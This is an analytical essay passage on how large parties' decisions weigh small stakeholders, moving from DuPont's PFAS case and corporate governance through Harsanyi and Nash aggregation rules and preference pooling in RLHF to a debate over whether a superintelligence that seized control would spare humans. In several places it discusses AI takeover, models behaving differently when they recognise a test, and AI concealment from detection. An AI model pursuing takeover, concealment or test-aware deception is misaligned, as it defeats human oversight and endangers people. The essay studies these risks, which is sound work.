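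In September, North Carolina and 11 local governments reached a deal that headlines put at $590 million. The North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Attorney General Jackson, DEQ Secretary Wilson announce nearly $600M deal with DuPont/Chemours* (2026) breaks this down into $455 million in payments over 10 to 15 years and a $135 million reserve in case Chemours can't meet its cleanup duties. ChemXplore's *DuPont, Chemours and Corteva settle PFAS claims tied to Fayetteville Works* puts the present value of the payments at about $355 million. In November, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to end nearly all injury claims over PFAS in firefighting foam, according to Law360's *3M Inks $7.35B Deal To Settle Most PFAS Foam Claims*.

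These sums would have mattered little to an executive in 1984. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, $1 billion paid in 2026 is worth about $20 million in 1984. Fortune (2026) puts DuPont, Chemours and Corteva's share of the New Jersey deal at up to $2 billion. Even if all of that had been due in 2026 as punishment for the 1984 decision, polluting would still have been profitable at any probability of punishment below about 13.5 percent.

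The payments may do more to deter a company choosing a new chemical today, because they make large sanctions easier to imagine. But individual victims still struggle to prove their cases. *No medical records, no case* (Fisher, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge dismissed more than 400 lawsuits over firefighting foam because the plaintiffs couldn't produce medical records. Enforcement also remains slow. In August 2025, a judge ordered Chemours to stop unlawful discharges at Washington Works, where it had been violating its permit for more than five years.

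### Does naming stakeholders help?

If companies neglect outsiders because they work for shareholders, lawmakers could try letting directors consider other people's interests too. More than 30 American states did this through "constituency statutes", mostly in response to the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. These statutes allow directors to weigh the interests of employees, suppliers, customers and others when deciding whether to sell a company.

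*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under these statutes over two decades. Such buyers often cut costs, so employees had good reason to want protection. Directors and executives negotiated higher prices for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but in 95 percent of cases they negotiated no limits on the buyer's freedom to fire employees (Agenda, 2020). The few protections they did negotiate were vague, and the people they were meant to help had no right to enforce them.

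The statutes therefore gave employees nominal representation that rarely affected the terms of a sale. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge in ProMarket (2020) that existing contracts may have protected some employees and suppliers. The sample also contains only completed sales, so it would miss a board that turned down a buyer for its employees' sake. Sales are an unusually hard test too, because many of the negotiators will soon leave and no longer need the workers' goodwill.

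Voluntary promises have had similarly little visible effect. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, committing their companies to serve all stakeholders. Two years later, these companies' governance documents still mostly put shareholders first, according to a study described in ProMarket (2022). The Business Roundtable told Fortune (2021) that the study was "deeply flawed" because the statement had never required companies to change their bylaws.

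That reply has some force, since a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its bylaws. Evidence about conduct is more informative. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no evidence that the signatories favoured stakeholders before or after signing, and found that they violated environmental rules more often than their peers. This doesn't show that signing made them worse, because companies with poor records may have had more reason to sign.

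Other defenders of stakeholder governance argue that these studies test too weak a version of it. The economist Colin Mayer, for example, wants companies to commit to a purpose that rules out profiting from harm, and wants ownership, incentives and law to hold them to it. Studies of statutes that merely permit concern for employees provide little evidence of how well his proposal would work.

Shareholders might also object to profiting from pollution. Shapira and Zingales consider whether DuPont could have put the 1984 decision to a shareholder vote, but doubt that this would have helped. One large shareholder had a lot of money at stake, and the executives probably wouldn't have told the others what they knew.

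### One objective, and what it leaves out

The economist Michael Jensen argued in a 2001 paper that companies should have a single goal, their long-term market value. A manager who must serve shareholders, workers, customers and the environment, with no rule for trading them off, can defend almost any decision. Nobody can then hold the manager to account, and the manager may pursue personal interests instead. The private equity sales fit this prediction well.

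Jensen's argument allows for concern for outsiders, because a weighted sum is also a single objective. But someone has to specify the weights, and the constituency statutes don't. Jensen accepted that maximizing a company's value can reduce social welfare when the company harms people who have no contract with it. He left that problem to governments, which set the rules for companies. This arrangement works poorly when a company helps write the rules and controls the evidence about harm, as DuPont did.

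Even a manager who cares about safety may neglect it if only production earns a bonus. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Suppose a plant manager divides 10 hours between production and safety, and chooses the division that maximizes

√(production hours) + √(safety hours) + bonus × (production hours)

The square roots represent the satisfaction of doing each job properly. With no bonus, the manager spends 5 hours on each. Although the manager cares about safety as much as before, a bonus of 0.1 per hour of production cuts the time spent on safety to 3 hours, and a bonus of 0.5 cuts it to just over half an hour.

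Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure one important task may do best to weaken the incentives for the others, or even pay a fixed wage. The employer could also give the tasks to different people. DuPont had a separate medical department, but business executives could overrule it. In 1984 most of the company's directors belonged to a bonus plan whose maximum payout depended on earnings.

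### How far the comparison with AI goes

Companies are an imperfect model for powerful AI systems because several things that restrain a company might restrain an AI differently or not at all.

Employees' consciences are one safeguard against corporate harm. They weren't enough at DuPont, where one insider later admitted keeping quiet to protect the pay that supported a family. But at 3M, an employee reported concerns about the chemicals to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would phase them out, and the victims' lawyer learned of C8 from that announcement. A company that replaced its staff with copies of one AI model could lose this safeguard, because if one copy saw nothing wrong, the others probably wouldn't either. However, developers can train a model to report serious harm, and a model doesn't need a salary to support a family. Whether this makes AI more or less worrying depends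 on how well that training works.

AI agents are more worrying than companies in two respects. The law sometimes makes companies pay for harm, but an AI agent loses nothing when a court fines its developer unless its objective includes that loss. Liability can still work indirectly by giving the developer a reason to train the agent differently, though the victims' interests may lose weight at each step. If the developer expects to pay for 10 percent of the harm, and training passes on only a tenth of that concern, the agent gives the harm a weight of 0.01. A more capable agent might also be better than DuPont's lawyers at avoiding detection.

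However, AI systems might be more patient than executives. An optimizer that valued a dollar in 2017 as much as a dollar in 1984 would have chosen the incinerator if the chance of having to pay was more than a few percent. Patience helps only if the optimizer cares about the eventual penalty, and it would also make the optimizer more willing to invest in long-term concealment.

Competition can work for or against small interests. Workers can leave a bad employer if others are hiring, and customers can buy elsewhere. But a company that spends money on protecting outsiders may lose business to one that doesn't, much as Meta argued about restrictions on teenagers. An AI system without rivals could avoid harming small interests without losing ground to a competitor, but anyone it treated badly would have no alternative to switch to.

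Dependence is probably the most worrying difference between companies and AI systems. Even a ruthless company needs workers and customers, which gives it a reason to look after some of the people it could harm. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance. If they came to need less human help, this reason to look after people would weaken for everyone, and more people would be in the position of DuPont's neighbours.

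AI is less worrying than corporations in one respect, because researchers can test it before it does harm. They can give a model the same decision thousands of times, varying the harm, the cost of prevention and the chance of being caught, whereas nobody can rerun DuPont's 1984 meeting with a higher chance of detection to see whether the executives would have chosen differently. The test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and it might not if it recognizes that it is being tested.

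## Rules for combining the values of large and small parties

So far, the village's treatment has depended on a weight that somebody had already chosen. Economists and philosophers have looked for ways to settle conflicts between parties that are easier to justify, but their rules give the weakest party very different amounts. When every unit of water is worth as much as the last, the village can get anything from 0 to 500 units of a 1,000-unit reservoir, depending on the rule.

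### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up weighted interests in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In a common modern version, it has three premises:

- Each party ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.
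- The planner ranks prospects by expected utility too, using a utility scale of its own.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for every party, the planner ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the planner ranks it higher.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the weighted sum in a few steps, using an example of two people who like different fruit. The same steps work for the city and the village. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and the planner's scale runs from 0 when both parties have their worst outcome to 1 when both have their best. The next step is to compare two gambles on a fair coin.

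| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | City gets c, village gets v | Both get 0 |
| Apart | City gets c, village gets 0 | City gets 0, village gets v |

In both gambles, the city has an even chance of c and the village has an even chance of v. Neither party has a reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so the planner must rank them equally. The value of giving the city c and the village v must therefore equal the value of giving only the city its c plus the value of giving only the village its v.

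The remaining step turns these separate values into weights. The city is indifferent between getting c for certain and having a probability c of its best outcome. If the village has its worst outcome either way, the planner must be indifferent too. The value of giving the city c alone is therefore c times the value of giving the city its best outcome alone, and the same reasoning applies to the village. The planner's total is

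(city's weight × c) + (village's weight × v)

where each weight is the value the planner places on that party having its best outcome while the other has its worst.

A planner that follows some other rule will break one of the premises. Suppose the planner can give the city and the village a utility of 4 each, or flip a coin to decide which gets 10 and which gets 0. Both prefer the coin flip, because it gives each an expected utility of 5. A planner that cares only about the worse-off party in each outcome will choose 4 for each, against the wishes of both. A planner that cares only about the party with the lower expected utility will choose the coin flip. But it then prefers the flip to either of its possible results, which expected utility theory rules out.

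Harsanyi's theorem is mathematically sound, although his own proof had a gap. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he tacitly assumed that any outcome for one party can occur alongside any outcome for another. Later proofs don't need this assumption, but they may not determine a unique set of weights. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a planner who violates the third premise only slightly will still use something close to a weighted sum.

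The premises are more controversial. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves describes several objections to the third premise. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself might reject the coin flip even though both parties want it. Other critics argue that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, which may be wrong.

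### How little the theorem guarantees

The theorem requires the village's weight to be positive but allows it to be arbitrarily small. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the theorem does not specify how to choose the weights. A planner that assigns 0.001 to the village and 0.999 to the other party satisfies every premise, and if benefits are linear, it gives the village nothing.

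Part of the difficulty is that the premises don't set a common unit of utility. As Greaves explains, a party's utility scale can be stretched or shifted without changing any of its choices, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare utilities between parties.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore add a premise of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also obtains equal weights by adding conditions to Harsanyi's.

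Equal weights prevent favouritism between individuals but still let a large group's gains outweigh a small group's losses. Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. If one person in a thousand lives in the village, the observer has a 0.001 chance of being a villager and would accept a plan that ruined the village as long as each city resident gained more than 1/999 of what each villager lost. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would instead choose whatever is best for the worst-off. Greaves notes that Rawls's answer requires a highly unusual theory of choice under risk.

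A sum of utilities can still favour the worse-off if each extra unit of well-being adds less utility than the last. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a planner can favour the worse-off in this way only if it also thinks a person should turn down some gambles that would raise their own expected well-being.

### Dividing the water by bargaining

John Nash proposed a different approach in 1950. Each party has a fallback, the utility it would get if the parties failed to agree, and the rule selects the division that maximizes

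(city's gain over its fallback) × (village's gain over its fallback)

*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived this formula. The result must not depend on the units of utility, must treat the parties symmetrically, must be Pareto-optimal, and must stay the same if options the parties wouldn't have chosen become unavailable.

The table compares what the village gets under several rules, with linear benefits and weights of 0.999 and 0.001 where the rule uses weights.

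| Rule | Village's units if neither party has a fallback | Village's units if the city could secure 900 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 500 | 50 |
| Nash bargaining with the weights as bargaining powers | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maximin | 500 | 500 |

Under Nash bargaining with no fallbacks, giving the village x units produces a score of (1,000 − x) × x, which is highest when x is 500. Multiplying the village's benefit by its small weight of 0.001 doesn't change this division, because it makes every possible score a thousandth as large. If the city can secure 900 units on its own, only the other 100 are open to negotiation. The score becomes (100 − x) × x, and the village gets 50.

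Weights matter again if they are used as bargaining powers. Anbarci and Sun credit this version to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. The rule raises the city's gain to the power 0.999 and the village's to the power 0.001 before multiplying them. With no fallbacks, maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms, so the village gets a thousandth of the water, or 1 unit.

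Maximin maximizes the lowest benefit, so it also divides the water equally here. It ignores fallbacks, so it assigns 500 units even to a city that could secure 900 alone and would have no reason to accept. Its result also depends on the units of benefit, as it did for the agent choosing among policies.

These rules treat a satiable interest very differently. Suppose the village needs 5 units of water to survive, gains from each of them, and gains nothing from more. Nash bargaining gives it 5 units, and so does maximin if the planner doesn't waste water. The weighted sum still gives it nothing, and the version of Nash bargaining with bargaining powers gives it 1 unit, which is too little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. If no party has a fallback, the village gets 4.975 units, slightly less than it needs to survive.

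### Fallbacks, copies and parties that are hard to satisfy

Nash bargaining protects a party with little weight, but not one with little power. Each extra unit that the city could secure alone reduces the village's share by half a unit, and if the city could seize the whole reservoir, the village would get nothing. Because the split depends on what each party could get without an agreement, each has an incentive to exaggerate that amount, as Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

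Institutions can change the fallbacks. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that every stakeholder in some shared AI systems could have the authority to order a shutdown. If the city's 900 units came from a dam that the village could shut down, the city's fallback would drop to 0 and the village's share would rise from 50 units to 500. Critch and Krueger warn that a malicious actor could abuse this authority when many people depend on the system.

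The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose 999 city departments each claim a separate place in the negotiation, and each benefits from the city's whole supply. The Nash formula then includes the city's gain as a factor 999 times, and the village gets 1 unit instead of 500. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected unequal bargaining powers with such copying. Copying could be a serious problem if the parties include digital minds.

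Maximin gives the village 500 units no matter how many departments ask to be counted as parties, because the departments all get the same benefit and adding them doesn't lower the minimum. This protection fails if each new party needs its own water. With 999 separate districts and one village, equal shares leave the village with 1 unit.

A party that is hard to satisfy can also take almost everything under maximin. Suppose a desert farm joins the city and the village, and needs 98 units of water to get the benefit that either of the others gets from 1. Maximin gives the farm 980 units and the other two 10 each. Nash bargaining with no fallbacks would give each party a third of the water, because its split doesn't depend on how much benefit a party gets per unit.

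A weighted sum has the opposite problem, because it can give everything to a super-beneficiary, which philosophers call a "utility monster". *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, considers this objection, and its author replies in the discussion that one can multiply the monster's utility by a small number. That works, but it means choosing a weight to get the desired result, and the same adjustment could make the village's utility count for almost nothing.

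### The moral parliament

The same rules can divide influence among moral theories. Someone who is 99.9 percent confident in one theory and 0.1 percent confident in another has to decide how much weight to give the unlikely one. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to that person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

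A theory with one delegate in a thousand would lose almost every decision under majority voting. If its chance of winning each decision instead equals its share of delegates, it has a 0.1 percent chance each time, which gives it something to trade. Suppose the parliament faces 1,000 decisions that matter equally to the majority, but the minority cares only about the one that determines whether a village survives. The minority's delegate can offer to support the majority on the other 999 in return for winning that one. The majority then loses one decision, the same number it would have lost on average without the deal, while the minority's chance of getting what it wants rises from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

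The trade works because the minority cares unusually strongly about a decision that matters little more to the majority than other decisions do. A minority theory would gain nothing from the trade if it cared equally about all 1,000 decisions or faced only one. Splitting a theory into many variants doesn't help it, because the variants have to share the same delegates.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the vote with Nash bargaining and treats a person's confidence in each theory roughly as that theory's bargaining power. If bargaining fails, one natural fallback is a lottery that picks a single theory to make the whole decision. When the benefits of water are linear, this lottery already gives the village an average of 1 unit, and bargaining can't improve on that for both sides. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the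 result depends on whether bargaining covers each decision separately or all of them together. Bargaining over all decisions together allows trades like the one above but is hardly practical.

A simpler option is to divide resources in proportion to confidence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* for donors unsure which charities to support, and report that some philanthropists already use something like it. Proportional division would also give the village 1 unit. A thousandth of the budget is useful to a charity that can use any amount, but a village that needs 5 units would do better with a one-in-five chance of getting all 5, which takes the same amount of water on average.

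### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky wrote that under his proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to stop an action than to start one. This helps a minority that mainly wants to be left alone, but a thirsty village needs the AI to act. The village would have to rely on other people's wishes, which might or might not be kinder after extrapolation.

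Yudkowsky didn't provide a formula for weighing strong wishes against numerous ones. The post on Harsanyi's theorem argues that the formula has to be a weighted sum, because an AI that used any other formula could make a choice that everyone thought was worse than an alternative. It recommends putting people's utilities on comparable scales and adding them up. It also argues against an extra term for equality, because such a term could lead the AI to overrule everyone.

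A commenter asks what happens if the AI must also leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose one agent wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90 percent turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. Neither will accept an AI that is certain to serve the other, but both would rather have an AI that gives each side an even chance than fight. The AI must therefore rank a coin flip above both of its possible results, which violates Harsanyi's second premise.

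One proposed solution is to flip a coin before building the AI, then give it the winner's goal. Both agents gain in expectation, and the finished AI maximizes an ordinary utility function. But the loser gets nothing, and one commenter objects that the AI never represents the two parties' joint preferences. The discussion also raises a moral objection to guaranteeing that no one ends up worse off. Such a guarantee would preserve slavery, because freeing a slave would make the enslaver worse off, while doing nothing would leave the slave no worse off than before.

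Parties outside the process have even less protection. CEV extrapolates the wishes of humans, so animals count only as far as people would care about them. The post assumes a fixed population, such as everyone alive now, partly because a changing one would give people an incentive to create, eliminate or alter others to shift the total.

### When the parties disagree about facts

A weighted sum with fixed weights causes problems if the parties have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Before they see the cake, Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

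An even split gives each of them 20. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. Critch and Russell prove that a robot can't produce this result if it looks at the cake and then maximizes a sum with fixed weights. Depending on the weights, it would either divide the cake the same way whatever its colour or be indifferent between two divisions, and at least one person would expect less than 27.

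It can be proved that any Pareto-optimal agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. The agent must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's model gave to what the agent has since observed. A party that predicts well therefore gains influence over the agent's actions, not just its beliefs. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

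The effect on a small party can be severe. Suppose the village starts with a weight of 0.001, and the planner makes ten observations, to each of which the village's model assigned half the probability that the city's model did. Each observation halves the village's weight relative to the city's, so after ten it has fallen by a factor of 1,024, to about one in a million. If the village's model had instead assigned each observation twice the probability that the city's did, the village's weight would have risen to about 0.51, slightly more than the city's. With linear benefits, the village would then get all the water.

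Both parties would agree to this in advance because each trusts its own model. But the village may predict badly because it is poor, for instance if it can't afford rain gauges. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to change its own. Critch acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence the other hasn't, and suggests parties might trade influence for information. A village that adopted the city's forecasts before the agreement would keep its weight of 0.001.

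Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them. A city that lost its bets might be able to take back control of the dam, but a village that lost probably couldn't.

Pareto-optimality guarantees a small party very little even before any bets, because a plan that gives the city everything can be Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that his result also doesn't account for the parties' fallbacks. He expects a workable negotiation to need a way to ensure that each party does at least as well as its fallback and a way to keep the parties honest about what they believe and want.

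### Language models trained on pooled preferences

Developers of language models combine many people's values, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model's input doesn't include who made each comparison, it has to fit one set of scores to people who disagree.

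Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the learned scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting method that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. An answer earns a point each time someone prefers it to another answer. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins although most people prefer A. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Whether the minority gets its preferred answer therefore depends on which other answers are in the data.

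The Borda count can help a fairly large minority in this way, but it hardly helps a tiny one. With three answers ranked in this pattern, the minority wins if it is more than a third of the people. With ten answers, it needs to be more than a tenth. A group with the village's share, one person in a thousand, would need more than a thousand answers to win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree, so a developer can avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. This is closer to maximin than to a sum, but a minority's ratings will only show up in the range if the data includes enough of them.

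Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied maximin directly in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They prove that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method sorts people into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest reward among the groups. They report that this improved results for minority groups by more than 33 percent over standard training, without making majority groups worse off.

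The method protects only groups that the sorting step finds. A group that supplies one comparison in a thousand might be sorted into a larger one, just as the readers of niche books disappeared from the recommender's simplified table. If the sorting step did find such a group, the results would depend on how the group's reward model was scaled, and a group that no answer could please might dominate training.

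It is also unclear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Williams found that some rules, including a product of the scores as in Nash bargaining, produced answers of about equal quality, and an earlier study by Bakker and colleagues also found that different rules behaved alike. However, Williams combined principles such as factuality and conciseness, which probably conflict less than groups of people with opposing values do.

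Another problem is that comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 90 percent of people would gain 0.01 from answer A instead of answer B, and the other 10 percent would lose 1. B is much better on average, but if people always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 90 percent of comparisons. If people choose more randomly when they hardly care, the majority might pick A only 52.5 percent of the time. A would then win about 47 percent of all comparisons, and B would win the rest. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, but a minority of one in a thousand would still be outvoted unless everyone else was almost perfectly indifferent.

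In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. For standard human feedback training and a popular shortcut called direct preference optimization, the distortion is at least about β, a number that describes how decisively people choose the answer they prefer. This holds even with no limit on how much the trained model may differ from the original. Developers normally set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

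They found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee. It is named for Nash's game theory, not his bargaining rule. The method looks for a mixture of answers that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. Lower distortion makes the average user better off, but it doesn't guarantee each user a minimum benefit. Even a method with no distortion would maximize an equally weighted average, so it would sacrifice a small group whenever everyone else gained more in total than the group lost.

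## Whether a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would spare them

Humans could themselves become stakeholders who carry little weight if a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, took control of the world against its developers' intentions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks there is a good chance that such a system would leave people alive if it cared slightly about them. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think it almost certainly wouldn't. All three want to prevent such a takeover, and Christiano thinks one would have a roughly 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

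The disagreement is partly about how the AI's values are structured, such as whether caring slightly about humans means giving them a fixed share of its resources. It is also about how likely training is to produce the right kind of concern. The rest is about what an AI would lose by sparing people during a takeover, when the loss might be too great for it to accept, even if it would be trivial later.

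### Christiano's argument

Christiano set out his view in 2023 in comments on Soares's posts, including *But why would the AI kill us?* He uses "kindness" narrowly to mean wanting existing weaker beings to get what they themselves want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping them get it.

His first premise is that humans are kind in this sense. He thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on such kindness. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for all of humanity, and people would gladly spend more than that on the environment, or even on respecting gods they don't believe in.

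He then argues that an AI's preferences would probably be messy and varied too. An agent with many loosely related preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them. Training would hardly select against a tiny amount of kindness, because an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to kindness performs almost exactly as well as one that devotes none.

The last premise is that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that doing so would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the AI's resources. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the extra resources.

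He concludes that if kindness toward humans made up a billionth of an AI's objectives, nobody would have to die. If it made up a trillionth, the AI might only store people's brain states and run them later. The argument doesn't cover AIs that dislike humans or want something incompatible with human survival.

### What sparing humanity would use up

The figure for Earth's share of sunlight is easy to check. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.5 × 10^11 metres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10^6 metres. The area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere is

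(6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10)

An AI that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose less than half a billionth of its power by leaving a gap for Earth. Keeping people alive could take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take more.

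Sparing humans may set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate and might boil the oceans, so to keep people alive it would have to slow down or move them into shelters first. Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the delay would very likely be less than a year and probably less than a month, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than sheltering people, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as "uploads", simulations of their brains running on computers, might take about a trillionth.

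### Why a low price isn't a reason to pay

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of his wealth, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is answering people who expect even an uncaring AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He adds that if an AI did care about humans, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because a fraction of Earth's own sunlight could keep everyone alive.

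Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and addressed this objection by noting that he gives away a great deal, but to causes he has chosen. Another commenter noted that Arnault can't send $77 to everyone, which would take more than $600 billion, whereas humanity is asking for only one Earth. But humanity might not be the only claimant. A superintelligence could have many AI predecessors, and it would need some reason to favour humans over them and every other species.

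The analogy therefore counts against the claim that size alone protects people. Greenblatt, who is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, also rejects that claim, and expects everyone to die if the AIs in control have no motive at all to keep people alive. The analogy does not affect Christiano's argument, which assumes some concern for humans.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AIs to be so easygoing that they leave most sunlight unused, because a company whose AI did very little would build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might create a successor that wasn't lazy, if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

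### A share of the budget or a fixed price

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending a small share of one's resources on it. If preserving Earth means losing one galaxy in a billion, the AI loses a hundred billion stars. An AI whose other goals had linear benefits would choose the galaxy over Earth, just as the planner with linear benefits gave the city all the water.

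Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to devote a billionth of its resources to humans even after learning how much a billionth could achieve. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would probably not do this. But he considers the kind of concern he describes natural because people have it. He suggests that even people who lean toward utilitarianism wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

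Another commenter thinks this mistakenly attributes a human quirk to a machine. People are insensitive to scale, but the commenter thinks an advanced mind couldn't share that trait without badly damaging its general abilities.

This disagreement is about the shape of an AI's values, and nobody can yet settle it by observing a superintelligence. The person in Greenblatt's example who refuses to kill for a galaxy may also be following a rule about how to treat others rather than comparing quantities, and such a rule doesn't weaken as the possible gain grows.

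In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that AI safety depends most on AIs rejecting opportunities to go rogue, and less on whether they want the same long-term future as people do. He thinks their motives for rejecting these opportunities needn't be especially human-like. But an AI that reliably rejected them would be unlikely to take over, so this is more useful as a plan for preventing a takeover than as a reason to expect an AI to spare humans after one.

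### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares accepts part of Christiano's argument. He thinks current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weaker beings in precisely the right way. But he doubts that an AI would care in that way.

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. It supposes that an AI has picked up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want", among millions or billions of others, and asks what the AI might do about it:

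- It might grant everyone's wishes within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.
- It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.
- It might upload everyone to a cluster of computers and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered the system became a permanent dictator.

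Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In each one, the AI does something that resembles caring about people, but few people would choose the result.

They also expect an AI's preferences to distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change them to suit its other preferences.

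Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between loading all human values into an AI at a low weight and loading only some of them. Suppose a life is only as good as its safety or its freedom, whichever is worse. An AI with a tiny weight on good lives might eventually provide some of each, once its larger goals were nearly satisfied. An AI that gave safety half the total weight, and freedom none, might confine people in extremely safe prisons. The second AI cares far more about a human value, but people do worse under it. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever.

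This is a strong objection to treating alignment as a percentage. A model that behaves well 95 percent of the time doesn't necessarily have 95 percent of human values, and even if it did, the missing 5 percent could be essential. But the objection doesn't show that an AI would lack the specific preference Christiano describes, for people to get what they want, whatever that includes.

### Whether kindness would ask first

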